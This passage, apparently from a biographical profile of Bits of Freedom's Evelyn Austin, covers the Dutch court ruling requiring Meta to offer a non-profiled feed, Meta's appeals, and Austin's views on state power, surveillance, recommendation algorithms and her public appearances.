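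Bits of Freedom did not get the €100 million maximum it had asked for. The court also rejected its argument that a small "v" beside the words "For You" did not make Instagram's other feed easy enough to find, because it thought users would recognise the symbol for a drop-down menu. The judges disregarded the complaint about missing functions because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. They also refused to extend the orders to Meta's American parent company and its Dutch subsidiary.

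Meta told Reuters that it was "confident in our compliance with the DSA" and would challenge the decision in full proceedings (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). Bits of Freedom reported on 21 May 2026 that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The Supreme Court will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri writes that a decision in Meta's favour could return Dutch users to the version of Meta's platforms that the rest of the EU has.

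When the court ruled in October, Bits of Freedom (2025) quoted Austin's colleague Maartje Knaap, who called the victory "a drop in the ocean". Austin spoke for the organisation from January 2026. In Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026), she said that a chronological feed brought back "the original reason we got hooked on these platforms", sharing our lives with friends and family. After the appeal, Bits of Freedom (2026) quoted her as saying that Meta "is not above the law". She said that Meta seemed "to a degree" to comply in the Netherlands, and called its continued violations elsewhere in Europe unacceptable. Austin led the organisation that sued and explained the case in public, but lawyers presented it at the appeal hearing, and the judgment does not mention her.

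Fabbri calls Meta's objection about jurisdiction legally unsound because private parties can enforce the DSA in court alongside regulators. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard, but that the EU Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means. Until that court decides, judges in other countries could read the same articles differently. Austin's claim that Meta is breaking the law elsewhere in Europe therefore remains unsettled, though a Dutch court has accepted its legal basis.

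It is also uncertain how much difference the new option makes. Bits of Freedom says the option gives users "unprecedented control" and increases democratic resilience, but has published no figures on how many people use it. Fabbri asks whether users will take up such controls. In August 2025 the European Commission was seeking outside researchers to study, among other things, how often people switch to feeds without profiling. Even if few people switch, those who do no longer have to repeat the choice every time they open the app.

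### Governments, surveillance and AI

In the Civitates article, Austin says that digital-rights organisations once wanted governments to stay far away from the internet, which they expected to regulate itself and spread power more evenly. Now they often ask governments for more regulation. But she does not regard the state as a reliable ally. She says corporate and government power have both grown far more than citizens' power, and that "we might soon see a marriage of big tech and Big Brother".

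These views are in tension, since regulation gives more power to the governments Austin distrusts. The Meta case suggests one way to limit the problem. The articles Bits of Freedom relied on give users choices and let them or their representatives go to court, without giving ministers any say over what appears in a feed.

Some American politicians see European platform regulation as a threat to free speech. In September 2025 the Dutch regulator for the Digital Services Act invited technology companies and civil society organisations, including Bits of Freedom, to discuss risks to the elections. Austin says a US House of Representatives report later cited the meeting as an example of European governments and organisations trying to interfere with free speech and elections. She called this "kind of a wake-up call" for an organisation that had never worked in a really hostile environment.

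The accusation does not fit the lawsuit, which did not ask Meta to remove anything, or Austin's defence of Women on Waves, in which she complained that a platform had removed too much. It is harder to judge whether the accusation fits the September meeting, because Austin does not say what the participants discussed or whether anyone asked for posts to be removed.

Austin also worries about the state's dependence on American technology. She estimates that about 70 percent of Dutch municipalities run almost entirely on Microsoft, and says that parliament, the police and hospitals rely on large technology companies too. She gives no source for the estimate, and the article contains no response from Microsoft or the Dutch government.

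Bits of Freedom has criticised surveillance by the Dutch state in detail, while Austin's own documented remarks about government surveillance are much more general. The organisation has drawn attention to a report by the CTIVD, which oversees the intelligence services, on how the AIVD and MIVD handle bulk datasets. In Bits of Freedom's summary of the findings, the services still did not have their processes in order and were not complying with the law.

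Austin has spoken about artificial intelligence mainly in the form of recommendation algorithms, which she says choose what people are "most susceptible to" in the company's commercial interest. Her colleague Nadia Benaissa represented Bits of Freedom in a Future Based podcast that covered AI and the law, opaque systems and the use of historical data to make predictions. Austin has made no comparable statement on AI legislation or chatbots.

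### In the press and at conferences

Journalists have often quoted Bits of Freedom without naming Austin. Bloomberg's June 2019 report on the Facebook test, for example, quoted a video by the organisation that called election manipulation a "piece of cake". Reuters did quote her on 10 March 2026, when she said she hoped the Meta ruling would eventually apply throughout Europe and that "we will keep pushing for that". There is no record of the dates of the earlier news appearances that Bits of Freedom mentioned in 2019, or of her exact words in them. There is also no record of her giving evidence at a parliamentary hearing. She disputed remarks made at the May 2019 round table by Facebook's speaker.

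Her conference appearances are poorly documented. transmediale, a Berlin festival for art and digital culture, listed her as a participant in 2023 and published a short biography, but no title or summary of a talk. The CPDP conference has a similar biography, followed by a statement from Bits of Freedom about government surveillance, manipulation by large companies and careless uses of data that hide and repeat discrimination. An older CPDP page has "No panels decided on yet" below her name. She reaches readers more regularly through Bits of Freedom's monthly English newsletter on technology and human rights, which lists her as its writer.
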